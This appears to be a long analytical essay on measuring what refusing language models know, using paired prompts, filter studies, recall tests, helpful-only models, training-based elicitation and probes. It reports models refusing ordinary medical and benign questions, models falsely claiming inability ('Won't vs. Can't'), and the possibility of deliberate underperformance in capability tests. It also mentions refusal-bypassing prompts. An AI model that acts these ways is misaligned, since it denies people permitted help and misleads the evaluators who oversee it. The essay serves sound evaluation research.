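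The letter-picking heads do suppress refusals, but they seem to account for only a small part of the effect. When Llama was given similar questions with options but no instruction about the answer's format, the probability of "I" was about 0.5. Adding the instruction to reply with a letter cut it to about 0.05. The instruction matters much more than the list of options, so the two forms differ in what the model is told to do as well as in whether it is shown the options.

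The results for Qwen are weaker. Its letter probabilities jumped in the same way, and the instruction had the same effect. But its similarity to the refusal direction was near zero in both forms, and switching off the letter-picking heads did not bring refusals back. The causal evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Explaining what the answer is for

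A model may also refuse because it misjudges why someone is asking. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) built CarryOnBench, a benchmark that tests what happens when users explain why they are asking. Its 398 questions look harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, a user taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media.

For each question, the researchers used other models' harmless answers to draw up a checklist of what the user needed to know, with 18 items on average. They then measured how much of the checklist each of 14 models covered under four conditions:

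| Condition | Average of the 14 models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 24% | 10.5% to 37.6% |
| The question with its purpose stated | 53% | 25.2% to 72.1% |
| A conversation in which the user never clarifies | 35% | 15.3% to 49.6% |
| A conversation in which the user clarifies | 60% | 37.0% to 75.2% |

The first two rows are close to a paired-prompt comparison in which the change of framing is a statement of purpose. With that statement, the models covered, on average, more than twice as much of the checklist. Zheng and colleagues say this confirms that the models withheld information because they misread the user's intent, not because their knowledge was limited.

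The conversations also support this view. Thirteen of the 14 models covered more of the checklist after the user clarified their purpose than when the purpose was given from the start, and the exception, DeepSeek-V3.1, covered only 1.3 points less. When a model's first reply covered nothing on the checklist, the conversation covered 48.4% of it once the user clarified. A model that lacked the information could not have supplied it just because it was told that the user was a student.

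However, the figures probably overstate how much the models had withheld. A stated purpose makes a request look safer, but it also indicates what to include. Someone taking a marketing course and someone writing a parody need different things, and the bare question doesn't show which is needed. Some of the gain therefore comes from more relevant answers rather than from information the model had been withholding. Longer conversations can also raise coverage, because an item counts if any reply includes it. Coverage rose by 11 points on average even when the user added nothing useful, compared with 36 points with clarification.

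Some of the extra help was harmful. Every model had more conversations with at least one harmful reply after clarification than after the first question alone. The share rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Zheng and colleagues scored the replies for harm but not accuracy, so these increases do not show that the models had accurate harmful knowledge.

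### When a filter does the refusing

The view is most convincing when a separate filter blocks the question, because the filter's decision does not depend on whether the model has the answer. The clearest example is probably Okonkwo and colleagues' July 2026 study of Claude Fable 5. They gave eight biomedical benchmarks to Fable 5, two older Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5. They marked every answer against a fixed key and recorded refusals separately.

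Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on six of the benchmarks, and none on the other two. The older Claude models and GPT-5 rarely refused anything. Where Fable 5 refused, its raw and answered-only accuracy were far apart:

| Benchmark | Refused | Raw accuracy | Answered-only accuracy | Raw accuracy of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing questions) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 94.3% to 96.0% |
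| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 71.7% to 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA, text (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 50.5% to 54.6% |
| MedXpertQA, images | 8.0% | 73.8% | 80.2% | 55.0% to 67.2% |
| PathVQA (images of tissue) | 41.5% | 17.0% | 29.3% | 5.3% to 21.6% |

Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, has lower raw accuracy than its predecessors on the first two rows, but Okonkwo and colleagues argue that it only showed less of the basic medicine it knew. Their comparison does not quite establish this, because it compares Fable 5's score on the questions it answered with the other models' scores on all the questions. If the refused questions were harder, this makes Fable 5 look more knowledgeable than it is relative to the other models. PubMedQA is also a poor test of stored knowledge, since each prompt includes the abstract that the question is about.

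The other models' answers help with the first problem. Fable 5 refused 222 MedQA questions and answered 36 wrongly. The other three models all answered the same 215 of these 258 questions correctly. At most 36 of those 215 were questions Fable 5 answered wrongly, so the other three all got at least 179 of the 222 refused questions (81%) right. Most of the refused questions were therefore not too hard for models of this kind. If Fable 5 knew and gave just those 179 answers, its MedQA score would rise from 79.7% to 93.8%, roughly level with the others.

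That is still an inference from other models' answers, and it works less well on harder tests. All three other models were right on only 34.6% of the questions that Fable 5 missed on PubMedQA, and on 13.0% of those it missed on the text version of MedXpertQA.

Okonkwo and colleagues also ran something close to a paired-prompt comparison on RareBench, a benchmark in which a model lists ten possible diagnoses for a set of symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases when the prompt described it as a system assisting a specialist physician. When the researchers gave it the refused cases again without that description, it answered 104 and put the right diagnosis first in 41 of those, or 39.4%. The other models had scored 20.9% to 27.7% on the full set.

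The 39.4% gives the view some support, but it covers very few of the refused cases. If the plainer prompt counts as a perfect twin, Fable 5 knew the top diagnosis in between 41 and 1,052 of the 1,115 cases, which puts its hidden accuracy between 4% and 94%. The answered cases were also unrepresentative. More than half of the refused cases came from one collection, made up largely of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. Fable 5 answered only 2 of those 624, so the 41 correct diagnoses are almost no evidence about that collection. (The paper gives the refusal rates for each collection as results of the first prompt, but they add up to the 1,011 refusals under the second.)

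### Whether a filter caused Fable 5's refusals

Okonkwo and colleagues were not sure that Anthropic's filter caused the refusals. They understood it to target biology that could help someone cause harm, but Fable 5 was refusing questions about ordinary anatomy and physiology. They had also read that blocked questions would go to Opus 4.8, yet all 1,945 refusals came back labelled as Fable 5.

Anthropic's own pages remove most of that doubt. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Fable 5 would hand over most requests related to biology and chemistry. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the launch version as blocking almost all biology queries. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, programmers who use the model directly have to turn on switching themselves, and until they do, a blocked request just stops. The researchers had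 used that kind of access, which explains the missing handover.

The refusals fit a broad biology filter. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the part of the exam that covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. The filter probably explains most of the refusals, though it may not explain all of them. Even so, Fable 5 may have known less about the blocked subjects than about the others.

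Anthropic offers the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5, and announced plans to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology filter. Someone with access to that version could test the view more directly, without twins or transfer rates, by giving it the 222 refused MedQA questions and counting the correct answers.

The refusal rates in the July study are probably out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the filter and reported about 85% fewer biology-related handovers in its tests. The change was meant to help with everyday health questions, education and clinical work, the sort of material MedQA covers. Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 40% fewer biology blocks than in Fable 5.1, though the filter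 still stops most biology research tasks. Fable 5.2 therefore has the same kind of safeguard but very likely refuses fewer exam questions. No one appears to have rerun the eight benchmarks on it, and a new refusal rate for MedQA can't be calculated from Anthropic's percentages because they come from its own tests of its products.

### Refusals that make a model look smaller

Refusals based on uncertainty are harder to reconcile with this view, because they are some evidence that the model lacks the answer. Anyone who holds the view must then claim that models are often unsure of answers they would get right.

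Li's test of obscure, harmless facts uses a model's score to estimate its size. Storing more facts takes more parameters, so a model that stores more is probably bigger. Among 93 open models of known size, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Li uses that relationship to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret, with a margin of error of about a factor of three. Refused questions earn no credit, so the test underestimates the size of a model that refuses often.

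The effect can be very large. The gap of 21.5 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused far more, corresponds to a ratio in size of

$$10^{21.5/15.9} \approx 22$$

Taken literally, the estimates give the older model about 1.1 trillion parameters and the newer one about 50 billion. The estimates for the Claude Opus models are similarly odd, rising from about 892 billion parameters for Opus 4.5 to 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6, then falling to 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li does not think the models shrank. The later ones refuse much more often, and the order largely reverses if wrong answers carry a small penalty, which favours models that refuse over models that guess.

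Comparing a model with itself is more persuasive because the result does not depend on what an earlier model had learned. Extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4.1's score enough to increase its estimated size on Li's scale from about 100 billion parameters to 850 billion. Extended thinking cannot have added facts to the model, so apart from some lucky guesses, the model must already have contained them. Li describes Opus 4.1 as a model that "knows but refuses", though some of the gain could have come from thinking helping it recall facts it would otherwise have got wrong.

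The evidence about Sonnet 4 is less direct. Li attributes its low score to refusal policy rather than capacity in the summary of findings, but cautions in the fuller discussion that whether a refusing model still knows the facts is "not directly measurable".

The caution is justified, because a more careful model could also be refusing questions where an older one would have made up an answer. Of the questions GPT-4.1 failed to get right on the three hardest tiers of the test, it answered 98% to 99% wrongly and refused almost none. The smaller GPT-5 models answered only 3% to 4% of theirs wrongly. Li notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also often made up answers to questions that Sonnet 4 refused.

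However, replacing a wrong answer with a refusal doesn't lower raw accuracy, and Sonnet 4's raw accuracy fell by 21.5 points, so bluffing can't explain the drop. Either Sonnet 4 withheld many correct answers or it never had them, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which.

The wording of the questions may add to the refusals. The questions about computer scientists, about a quarter of the test, tell the model to say so if it does not know the person. Two models with the same knowledge could score quite differently if one needs to be much surer than the other before it gives a name. Li proposes trying to recover the refused answers by changing the prompts or the model's internal activity. Any correct answers recovered beyond what guessing would produce would show that at least that many refusals had hidden something the model knew.

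## The view that a matched prompt measures something else

Rewording a question can make a model less likely to refuse, but it can also make the question easier, and sceptics about paired prompts think it often does. In their view, a correct answer to a twin shows that the model can answer the twin, but any conclusion about the original needs further evidence. They can accept the Linux example and still doubt many of the twins that testers use.

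A more radical version of the view is that there is no single amount that a model knows. If a model is right about 90% of a set of facts when asked one way and 60% when asked another, neither figure is obviously the true one. A paired-prompt comparison would then show how the score changes with the prompt, rather than reveal hidden knowledge.

### Recognising an answer and recalling it

The objection is easiest to see when an open question is paired with a multiple-choice version. Someone who can't name the capital of Kazakhstan may still pick Astana from a list of four cities, because they only have to recognise the name. A list also lets people answer by elimination. If the question is who painted *The Night Watch*, and the options are Rembrandt, Beethoven, Newton and Napoleon, they only need to know that the last three were not painters.

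Sometimes a model can answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list with Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also pick it after inferring that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some real knowledge.

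Models that see only the answer options sometimes pick the odd one out and sometimes try to guess the missing question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options from three tests without the questions. On grade-school science, GPT-5 picked the right option 55.7% of the time, about twice the rate expected from blind guessing. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked a car engine as the best demonstration of a reaction that gives off heat, because the other options (a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle) all belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle. On the same science test, models' guesses at the missing question matched the real one 83% of the time when they chose the right option, and 9% of the time when they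 chose a wrong one. Success without the question therefore doesn't prove that a model is ignorant of the answer, but it also isn't evidence that the model could have given the answer without seeing the options.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to choose answers from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic subjects with four options per question, and 41% on a harder version with ten. Right and wrong options evidently differ in ways unrelated to the question. This does not show that models rely on those differences when they can see the question. Without the special training, the same Qwen model scored only 23% on the harder version.

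Removing the options shows more directly how much they help. When Chandak and colleagues did this for a set of graduate-level science questions that people could answer without options, models' scores fell by more than 20%. They also compared another Qwen model's multiple-choice results on difficult maths problems with its free answers. In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice result was misleading, the model had chosen the right option for a problem it could not solve unaided.

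The WMDP questions, which Epifantsev and colleagues used to argue that Llama knows what it refuses to say, have the same weakness. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology part. The standard correction for guessing would convert that score to 28% of answers known. Researchers can drop the questions that models can guess from the options, as *Deep Ignorance* does, but a tester who uses the full set for twins will count some of those guesses as knowledge.

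### From a fact to a procedure

A matched prompt that asks for one fact is even weaker evidence when the original asks for a whole procedure. A model may identify yeast as the ingredient that makes bread rise but be unable to write a working recipe, which also needs the right quantities, temperatures, times and order. Small gaps in knowledge add up. If a procedure has ten steps and the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each right, it will get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

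A model can also state a principle and fail to apply it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested this with market games in which competing sellers choose where to set up. GPT-4.1-mini stated the right principle in 27% of 135 trials and acted correctly in one trial. GPT-5-mini stated it equally often and acted correctly in 15% of trials. A tester who asked only for the principle would have overestimated both models and missed the difference between them.

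A model may give the right dates for the First Punic War when asked only for them, but get them wrong in a longer task such as an essay on Rome. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) treats this pattern as a failure to retrieve a fact that the model has, and wrong answers to both prompts as a gap in its knowledge.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

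Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how common such failures are. The team, from Google Research, built a test called WikiProfile, with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model has stored the fact. They give the model the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name would appear, and have it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. Four more test whether it can recall the fact without that text. Two of these ask for the bassist in different wordings, and the other two are reverse questions, which name the bassist and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

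Calderon and colleagues put each question to 13 models eight times with extended thinking and eight times without. They counted a fact as stored if the model, without thinking, was usually right on at least one of the two storage questions. They counted it as known if the model was usually right on all four recall questions. The results for four of the models, as shares of all the facts, were:

| Model | Stored | Stored, and known without thinking | Stored, but known only with thinking | Stored, but not known either way |
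|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |

GPT-5 had stored 95% of the facts but could reliably recall only 62% without thinking. Refusals do not explain the difference, because when a model failed, it had nearly always given a wrong answer. Fewer than 5% of replies were too vague to mark or did not attempt an answer, and Calderon and colleagues left those out of the scores.

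Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. But it could recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited.

Models also had trouble with reverse questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. When the models could see a list of options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Models could often recognise the name of Paterson's band when they could not produce it.

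Thinking let models trained to use it produce 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall without it, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored, since such simple questions require little reasoning. Thinking also cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

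These results support the idea that models have much more knowledge than their answers show, and that a different prompt can bring it out. But a stored fact that the model cannot recall does not add to hidden accuracy. If GPT-5 refused to name Paterson's band, but would have named the wrong one if it had answered, the refusal did not hide a correct answer. A twin that listed the band among four options could wrongly suggest that it did.

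The gap between stored and known facts comes partly from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four would pass them all only 66% of the time. The storage questions also come with about 100 words of context, which is far more help than most matched prompts would give.

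Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions worded like the Wikipedia article with more conversational versions, and found no significant differences. The tests compared overall success rates, so a model could still have got some facts right only in one wording and others only in the other. But the result is some evidence against the sceptics, because it suggests that changing the wording alone does not usually make a question much easier. Matched prompts that keep the question open and ask for the same thing are therefore safer than those that add options or reverse the question.

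### When tests of knowledge disagree

If what a model knows were a definite quantity, different ways of measuring it ought to agree. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six methods for deciding whether a model knows the answer to a question. The methods fall into four groups:

- **Confidence.** One method looks at the probability the model gives its answer, and another asks the model how confident it is. Both use a cutoff below which the model counts as not knowing.
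- **Internal activity.** A small classifier learns to predict from the model's internal activity whether it knows the answer.
- **Follow-up questions.** One method asks the model whether its answer was correct, and another asks whether it needs more information.
- **An extra option.** The tester adds "none of the above" to the list, and the model counts as not knowing if it picks that.

The researchers tried these methods on multiple-choice questions, using open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of the methods gave almost opposite results. On a test of common sense about everyday situations, asking Mistral-7B for its confidence led to the same verdict as offering it "none of the above" on only 7% of questions. On MMLU, the two methods agreed 54% of the time. The pair that agreed most often, offering "none of the above" and asking whether the model needed more information,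 matched on 62% to 89% of questions, depending on the model and the test.

A method could also give inconsistent verdicts on the same question. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the answer options in MMLU questions, 61% to 97% of a method's verdicts stayed the same, depending on the method and the model. In their summary, they give a lower figure of around 40%, but that is an overlap score, which can be low even when most verdicts stay the same. It is calculated by comparing the questions judged known before and after the shuffle, and separately comparing those judged unknown. If a method rarely judges anything unknown, a few changes in that small group can greatly lower the whole score. For the "none of the above" method on a Llama model, the overlap score was 0.39 even though 91% of the verdicts had not changed.

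Two methods that each called a random half of the questions known would agree about half the time. To agree on only 7%, one method has to call nearly everything known while the other calls nearly everything unknown. Zhao and colleagues found that the automatic procedure for setting cutoffs sometimes chose values as extreme as 0.01 or 0.98, which would have that effect. So much of the disagreement is probably about where to set the cutoff between known and unknown. Sceptics are right that the label "known" depends heavily on the method, but this is weaker evidence that the knowledge itself is unstable, and Zhao and colleagues blame the methods more than the models. A paired-prompt comparison marks answers against a key, so it has no confidence cutoff to set.

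Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on today's strongest models, and the results of related work are mixed. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that frontier models gave the same answer to a direct question and to a step-by-step version of it about 70% of the time. But in 67% of the disagreements both answers were wrong, which looks more like missing knowledge than knowledge the models could use with only one of the prompts. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), which included GPT and Gemini models, found that small changes to a prompt mattered less when models could answer freely than when they had to reply with a single token. Most of the effects on free answers were not statistically significant.

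*GRADE* (2026) describes a newer method for detecting missing knowledge and reports that paraphrasing hardly affects it. The tests covered only paraphrases that did not change whether the model answered correctly. That is a fair way to test a detector, but it leaves out the cases that sceptics worry about most, where paraphrasing does change whether the model answers correctly.

Changing the format still makes a large difference. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. A model with 9 billion parameters reliably answered only 12% of the test questions correctly in all four formats. Training it on other questions in all four formats raised this to almost 20%. Since the training did not include the test questions, much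 of the improvement probably came from better use of facts the model already had.

Recent commercial systems have this problem too, and multiple-choice options do not always help them. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) gave seven systems, including Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, six difficult patient cases in both multiple-choice and open form. The verdict changed with the format in 16 of the 42 comparisons. In ten of these the system passed only the open version, and in six only the multiple-choice one. On one case about the neck, all seven passed the open version and only one passed the multiple-choice version. But six cases are very few, and each system answered each version only once, so some verdicts might have changed if the researchers had asked the same question again.

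### Right letters without good reasons

A model can also choose the correct letter on a multiple-choice question without being able to explain the answer as well as that choice suggests. An experiment in 2026 used six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained by a different unlearning method to lose the biology knowledge that WMDP tests. The original model scored 73% on WMDP's biology questions. The experimenter then altered the internal activity of the unlearned versions to see whether the knowledge would come back. In two of them, accuracy rose from 28% to 54% and from 34% to 58%.

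These scores came from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the experimenter also had the two models write out answers to a sample of the questions where the chosen letter had changed. Only 40% of one model's answers and 47% of the other's included reasoning that supported the correct option. In another 37% and 43%, respectively, the explanation was incoherent or contradicted the choice. The rest had the right letter but no explanation that supported it.

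The other recovered answers were not necessarily all guesses, because unlearning had also damaged the models' ability to explain themselves. Even on questions they had got right both before and after the change, the two models gave good supporting reasons for only 63% and 60% of their answers. The share was lower for the recovered answers, but not hugely, and the samples were small. A third version gives a stronger reason for caution about multiple-choice scores, because its score rose from 27% to 56% while it produced incoherent text whatever the prompt.

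An ordinary model that refuses some questions has not been through unlearning, so it would probably explain its choices much better. Still, a tester who uses multiple-choice twins can check a sample of the model's answers by asking it to explain them.

### How much calibration can fix

Supporters of paired prompts have a good reply to much of this: twins need not be as hard as the originals, because the calibration step measures the difference. Suppose that, among the questions a model answers in both forms, it picks the right option 90% of the time but gives the right open answer only 60% of the time, and never gets the open version right when it gets the twin wrong. The transfer rate is then 67%. If the model also gets 90% of the twins right for the refused questions, the estimate of its hidden accuracy is 60%, not 90%. Calibration can also handle twins that ask for one fact from a longer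 procedure, if the model answers enough of the full procedures to measure how often it gets them right. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest against comparisons without calibration, such as the one by Epifantsev and colleagues.

Testers can also avoid answer options altogether. Chandak and colleagues found that a language model given the reference answer can grade free answers about as reliably as a person, and that even a small model does this well. Open-ended twins make lucky guesses much less likely and make it impossible to eliminate options from a list. But when Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions with a single clear answer that did not depend on the list, they lost more than half, and the rest leaned towards science and maths, so hidden accuracy on those questions might not hold for the whole test.

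Calibration also assumes that the gap between recognising and recalling is the same for refused questions as for answered ones, and WikiProfile gives reason to doubt this. If Gemini 3 Pro answered all the questions about popular pages and refused all those about obscure ones, and the twins detected every stored fact, the transfer rate from the popular pages would be 84.6%. Since the model has stored 94.5% of the obscure facts, its hidden accuracy would be estimated at 80%, but it could recall only 60% of them. Real refusals would rarely divide so neatly, but a model that refuses when unsure will tend to refuse questions about obscure facts, so calibration would often overestimate hidden accuracy.

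Calibration also doesn't settle whether there is a single amount that a model knows. GPT-5 had stored 95% of the WikiProfile facts. It had stored and could recall 62% of all the facts without thinking, and 83% with thinking. Each of these percentages is a reasonable answer to how much it knows. Hidden accuracy is more definite because it concerns a particular set of prompts under particular settings, but someone still has to choose the prompts and settings. A developer looking for needless refusals would want the prompts that users normally write. Someone assessing risk may care more about what a persistent user could get by asking in many different ways, and one twin per question could miss a lot of that.

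## The view that only training or a look inside can bound what a model knows

Some safety researchers think that no set of prompts can show that a model lacks a piece of knowledge, because a persistent user can ask for the same fact in hundreds of ways and testers have time to try only some of them. In their view, a paired-prompt comparison can at best establish a minimum for what a model knows. They think that anyone who needs to be sure the model knows no more than that, perhaps before releasing it, has to train it to do its best or examine its internal activity.

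A model's own account of its abilities is not enough to establish what it knows. *Won't vs. Can't*, a 2025 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that Claude models sometimes claim to be unable to do a harmful version of a task they can otherwise perform. A tester who believed this claim would record a refusal as a lack of ability.

### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose a tester asks a model for 100 capital cities and it gets 70 right. The tester rewords the other 30 questions, and the model gets 8 of those. Apart from lucky guesses, it knows at least 78 capitals, which is a lower bound. Another wording might add a few more or none. If $F_p$ is the set of facts that the model gives in response to wording $p$, then

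$$\Big|\bigcup_{p\ \text{tried}} F_p\Big| \;\le\; \Big|\bigcup_{p\ \text{possible}} F_p\Big|$$

An upper bound on what a model knows is a figure that its knowledge cannot exceed. Trying more wordings of a prompt can draw out more of that knowledge, but it never shows that nothing remains.

Guessing can make even the lower bound too high. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten attempts, so a tester who counts a fact as known after one success will credit the model with knowing nearly everything. It is safer to count a fact only if the model usually answers at least one wording correctly.

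In the worked example with 1,000 questions, the worst-case figure of 82% is an upper limit on the model's score on those prompts, not on its knowledge. The model got 180 questions wrong, and it may have stored some of those facts without being able to recall them, as GPT-5 often had in WikiProfile. A different prompt or further training could then raise the total above 82%.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a test that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. The evaluator chooses the measure, builds a similar task, gets the model to do as well as it can, and extrapolates from the result. Suppose a museum uses a model as a guide and doesn't want it to give visitors the answers to a treasure hunt. The measure could be how many answers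 visitors get from the model in a season. The museum might hire people to question the model for a week and use their results to estimate the most answers visitors would get.

That estimate is believable if the hired testers are more skilled and more determined than any visitor. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone attackers. So, contrary to the strictest version of this view, prompts can give a usable upper bound on what a particular group of people will get from a model. The bound lasts only until better techniques become public, so developers have to repeat the tests. It also doesn't cover abilities that the testers never saw but that something in real use might bring out. To deal with that, Redwood Research considers testing a version of the model that does not refuse, and training the model on the task itself.

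### Testing a version that does not refuse

Developers can train a "helpful-only" version of a model, which learns to follow instructions but not to refuse requests, and use it for many tests. In the worked example, they would ask this version the 400 refused questions and count the right answers, with no need for twins or a transfer rate.

The helpful-only version is not quite the same model, because it was trained differently. To check how closely they match, a tester can compare the two versions on questions they both answer. Suppose the ordinary model gets 420 of its 600 answered questions right, and the helpful-only version gets 426 of the same 600, nearly always the same ones. If the helpful-only version also gets 270 of the 400 refused questions right, the ordinary model's hidden accuracy is probably close to 67.5%. This estimate still assumes that the two versions match as well on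 the refused questions as on the others, but a paired-prompt comparison needs a stronger assumption because it lacks answers to the refused questions themselves.

A helpful-only version may still do worse than it could. Redwood Research points out that it might keep some aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate how a person would respond when another approach would suit it better. It might also underperform deliberately. Training probably removes an aversion that affects many requests, if the developer includes some harmful ones. It is less likely to remove a habit that appears only in a few tests, because the training may never cover them. A low score from a helpful-only version is therefore much better evidence of ignorance than a low score from the ordinary model, but only if the developer can make a good case that the model has no such habit.

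Lifting some of the safeguards around a model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, may not produce the same evidence, because the model itself can still refuse to answer.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Training a model on the tested task can reveal knowledge because changing a habit is easier than teaching a body of facts. Redwood Research notes that very few examples can train a model out of refusing, since "do not refuse" is a simple rule. If a little training raises the score sharply, the model probably had the knowledge already.

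The training itself could teach the model the answers. In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a way to avoid this when testing whether unlearning has removed facts from a model. They train the model on some of the facts it should have lost, then test it on others that can't be guessed from those. In a harmless example, a tester might train the model on the birth years of 100 composers, then ask for those of 100 others. Knowing Haydn's birth year doesn't help the model guess Dvořák's, so if its score on the second 100 rises from 10 to 60, it must have stored most of those extra 50 dates before the training.

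When Deeb and Roger tried this on unlearned models, accuracy on the untaught facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (凤凰网, 2026). The unlearning had mostly made the facts harder to retrieve.

Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, so a recovered answer may come from the evaluation itself. Testers can estimate the size of this effect by giving the same training to a model that never had the facts. If that model gains 5 points and the model under test gains 50, the added information explains only a small part of the improvement.

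Training can also fail to bring out everything a model can do. Redwood Research describes a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. With so few tasks, one of the test tasks may give the model a reason to do badly that never came up in training. Human demonstrations can also hold a model back if it would do better with a strategy that no person would use. These problems matter more for long procedures than for questions with short answers, where the tester can write many training examples and there is little strategy involved.

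A score after training is still only a lower bound, because different training might have raised it further. To treat it as an upper bound, the developer has to argue that any tendency to underperform on the test would also have appeared in training, and that training would have removed it.

### Predicting withheld answers from internal activity

Researchers can also try to read an answer from a model's internal activity without getting the model to state it. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to that activity. As a model reads a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of them. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. To find the weights, researchers use examples for which they already have the value they want to predict. If example $i$ has the list of numbers $x_i$ and the known value $v_i$, the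 best weights $w$ are those that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(v_i - w \cdot x_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The $\lambda$ term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to memorise the training examples. The researchers then test the probe on examples they left out of training.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, used probes to predict answers that models normally refuse to give. They studied three small open models, Yi-6B-Chat and the Gemma 2 models with 9 billion and 2 billion parameters. They asked for numbers about countries, occupations, political figures and made-up personal names, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The models tended to refuse these questions because the questions seemed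 harmful or the answers were uncertain.

The researchers first got the models to answer, with two types of prompt that bypass refusals, and dropped the cases where this failed. They then fitted the probes to the models' activity on the sentence "This document describes", followed by the name of the country, occupation or person. The sentence did not mention IQ or any other attribute.

They measured success by the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the answers and 0 when there is no linear relationship. For the larger Gemma model, most correlations were around 0.7 and some exceeded 0.9. The other two models did significantly worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. For a country's average IQ, the correlation was above 0.8 across the models.

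These are strong results for such a simple method, but a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in the answers unexplained. The figures are also slightly inflated, because each comes from the layer that gave the best result. The probes did much worse on political figures and made-up names. The poor result on made-up names is expected, since a model could not have learned anything about them.

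Shrivastava and Holtzman also fitted probes to the base models, the versions from before developers train them to follow instructions and refuse. Base models answered the questions without special prompting. On many questions, a probe fitted to the base model predicted the refusing model's answers about as well as a probe fitted to the refusing model itself. This worked best for countries and often failed for political figures and made-up names. Where the base-model probe worked, its success is good evidence that the later training left the information largely as it was, because the probe was not fitted to the later model.

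In a last experiment, the models compared pairs of subjects, for example by saying which of two countries has more income inequality. The researchers sampled 15,000 pairs for each type of subject and turned the replies into rankings. For occupations, the larger Gemma model's rankings by IQ and by share of women agreed well with the probes' predictions (rank correlations above 0.7). Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the models actively use the information the probes found. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the rankings could correlate with the probes' predictions without that information causing the rankings. The researchers also had to get around the models' refusals to obtain the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that the information affects ordinary replies.

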